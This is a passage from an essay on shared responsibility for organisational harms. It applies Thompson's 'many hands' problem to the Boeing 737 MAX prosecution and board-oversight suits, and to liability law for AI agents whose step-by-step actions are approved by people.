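Each judge is consistent, but a majority votes for a retrial even though majorities reject both possible grounds for one. The court must choose between following its votes on the grounds and following its vote on the result. Either way, its position will not simply be the sum of the judges' opinions.

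Similarly, a board that votes on changes one at a time can approve a package that every member would have rejected. Suppose three members vote on changes X, Y and Z. The first thinks only X is unsafe, the second only Y, and the third only Z. Each change passes by two votes to one.

We can therefore say that the board approved something none of its members would have approved. But a board can't feel guilty or go to prison, and if a court fines the company, the cost falls on shareholders, employees or customers who may have had no part in the decision. Thompson adds that holding only the organisation responsible treats its members as all equally guilty or all equally innocent. He thinks a court can fine an organisation without first settling whether it is a moral agent, since the fine can deter and compensate either way.

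### When ignorance of the total is an excuse

A person who approves every step herself has the weakest excuse, because she has seen all the changes and only had to take notes to keep track of them. The warehouse reviewer, for example, could not plausibly claim that she didn't know about the first nine increases.

When someone new takes over approvals, the file she receives may show only the latest change. She can still ask what the original plan was and how far the project has moved from it. If asking takes only a phone call and lives may depend on the answer, failing to ask is negligent. If she asks and a colleague she has good reason to trust gives her a wrong figure, she has a good excuse. If nobody kept the original plan, more of the fault lies with whoever set up the process.

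The approver's position is harder when an AI agent proposes the steps, because the agent describes each request and chooses when to make it, and one person may have to answer hundreds. It would be unfair to treat each approval as informed consent to the combined result. Blaming the agent instead would be of little use, since it has no money to pay damages. Much of the responsibility therefore belongs to the people who decided what the agent could do without asking, how many requests one person had to judge, and whether software would add up the changes.

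Thompson's standard also becomes stricter as people learn. He expects competent officials to anticipate common patterns of organisational failure. Someone managing a long series of waivers today has two Shuttle accidents to learn from, so she can hardly claim that nobody could have foreseen the danger.

### The 737 MAX in court

In January 2021, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. The charge was based on the conduct of two Boeing technical pilots, who had misled the FAA group that decided how much extra training pilots needed. It did not cover the gradual growth of MCAS. The department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* postponed the prosecution for three years in return for payments and reforms. Boeing accepted responsibility for what its employees had done.

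In the same agreement, prosecutors wrote that the misconduct was "neither pervasive across the organization" nor aided by senior managers. Other Boeing employees had told different FAA officials about the expanded role of MCAS. Boeing had thus both disclosed the change and concealed it, which makes it hard to attribute a single state of mind to the company. Prosecutors could charge the deception because identifiable people had carried it out. They charged nobody with letting a limited function grow, revision by revision, into a dangerous one.

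Boeing agreed to pay $2.51 billion, including $1.77 billion to airlines, $500 million to the victims' families and a fine of $243.6 million, which equalled the amount it had saved by avoiding simulator training. A fine equal to the gain deters a company only if it expects always to be caught. If it had an even chance of escaping, the fine would on average take only half of the gain. But Boeing's total payment was about ten times the fine, so the deception was hardly profitable.

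Prosecutors charged only one individual, Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX. His lawyers called him a scapegoat, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022.

In January 2024, two days before Boeing's agreement was due to expire, a panel called a door plug blew off another 737 MAX in flight. The Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal. In May 2025, after a change of administration, the department offered a new deal without a guilty plea. According to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026), Boeing would pay the families $444.5 million more, pay another fine of $243.6 million, and spend $455 million on compliance, safety and quality.

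O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025. He wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public" (FlightGlobal), but concluded that he had no power to refuse the government's request. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in March 2026. In May it declined to rehear the case, according to *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026).

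Paul Cassell, a lawyer for some of the families, complains in Reason's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the same appeals court called their challenge premature in 2023 and too late in 2026. O'Connor had ruled in 2022 that the Justice Department violated the families' rights by not consulting them about the first agreement, but later found that he could not offer a remedy. Not all the families wanted a trial. Boeing's lawyer said more than 60 supported the 2025 deal, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026), and prosecutors argued that a jury might have acquitted the company.

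Holding the company liable got money to the families, which convicting one pilot could not have done, but it did much less to establish who was at fault. The company paid billions of dollars, and no court ever decided who should have watched the whole design.

### Liability for what AI agents do

So far, courts and legislators have mostly kept responsibility for AI systems with people and companies. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot on its website was responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to compensate a customer it had misinformed. California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, similarly prevents defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute what caused the harm, or argue that others share the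 fault.

Arguments about shared fault could matter when people approve an agent's work step by step. If a customer sues the developer, the developer can show a log in which the customer's own staff approved every action. The staff can reply that the agent never showed them what those actions added up to. A court would then have to decide what the staff could reasonably have noticed, which is close to Thompson's question about negligent ignorance.

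The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product. For products put on the market after 9 December 2026, people can claim compensation from the maker of a defective AI system for injury, or for damage to private property or data, without proving that the maker was careless. The directive would help less when the harm comes from a series of reasonable-looking steps, because it may be hard to call software defective when it did what its users approved. It also doesn't cover a business's own financial losses. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims involving AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

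US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would let people sue developers over defective AI systems under federal law, and could make companies that use such systems liable if they substantially modified or misused them. Like the European directive, it is mainly about defective products. A company could comply with either without anyone measuring how far an agent had moved from its approved plan.

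### A named owner or a liable organisation

Thompson proposes naming people in advance who must watch how an organisation makes decisions and correct its weaknesses. If they fail, it will be clear whom to blame, even when many others contributed to the disaster. This avoids some of the difficulty of assigning blame afterwards. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 deliberately named no culprits, and one of its chairmen later said that naming them would have "blown the commission apart".

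These overseers have to be both independent and well informed, and Thompson acknowledges that the two can conflict. Much of the best information comes from friendly colleagues inside the organisation, and overseers may come to depend on them. He also concedes that his solution to the problem of many hands adds more people, though with more clearly defined duties.

In 2021, the Delaware judge Morgan Zurn allowed shareholders to pursue a claim that Boeing's directors had failed to oversee safety (*In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*). The shareholders alleged that no board committee was specifically responsible for aircraft safety before the 737 MAX crashes, and that the audit committee never mentioned safety in connection with the plane from its development to its grounding. Zurn accepted these allegations as true at that stage of the case. The parties settled for $237.5 million,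 payable to Boeing, and Boeing agreed to have a board committee devoted to aerospace safety.

That committee did not prevent the door-plug failure in January 2024. Shareholders sued again, and in August 2026 Zurn dismissed the case in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (2026). The full board had discussed safety at every meeting, and the safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years. Its members received figures on defective parts, lost tools and repeated repairs. Much of this information was unrelated to the causes of the failure, and Zurn found no warning that the directors had ignored in bad faith. In *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, law firm partners Yim, Cohen and Weiden write that the ruling may narrow directors' liability.

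Zurn's decision is reasonable, because directors who receive reports and respond to them shouldn't have to pay for every accident. But it means that naming an overseer doesn't guarantee that anyone will be legally responsible when the total goes wrong. An owner of the total needs more specific duties than a committee that reviews safety in general. She should have to apply a cumulative test and have the power to stop work when the plan fails it. Without that power, she could easily become a scapegoat for other people's decisions.

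Holding the organisation liable spares victims from having to find out which employee knew what. It also gives senior managers a reason to appoint a capable owner and listen to her. But a company may then avoid keeping a running total, because the record could later be used to prove that its managers should have known. Delaware law partly counters this, because directors can be liable for making no effort to set up a reporting system as well as for ignoring its warnings. For AI agents, lawmakers could go further and presume that a company knew the total whenever it let an agent work through a long series of approvals without keeping count.
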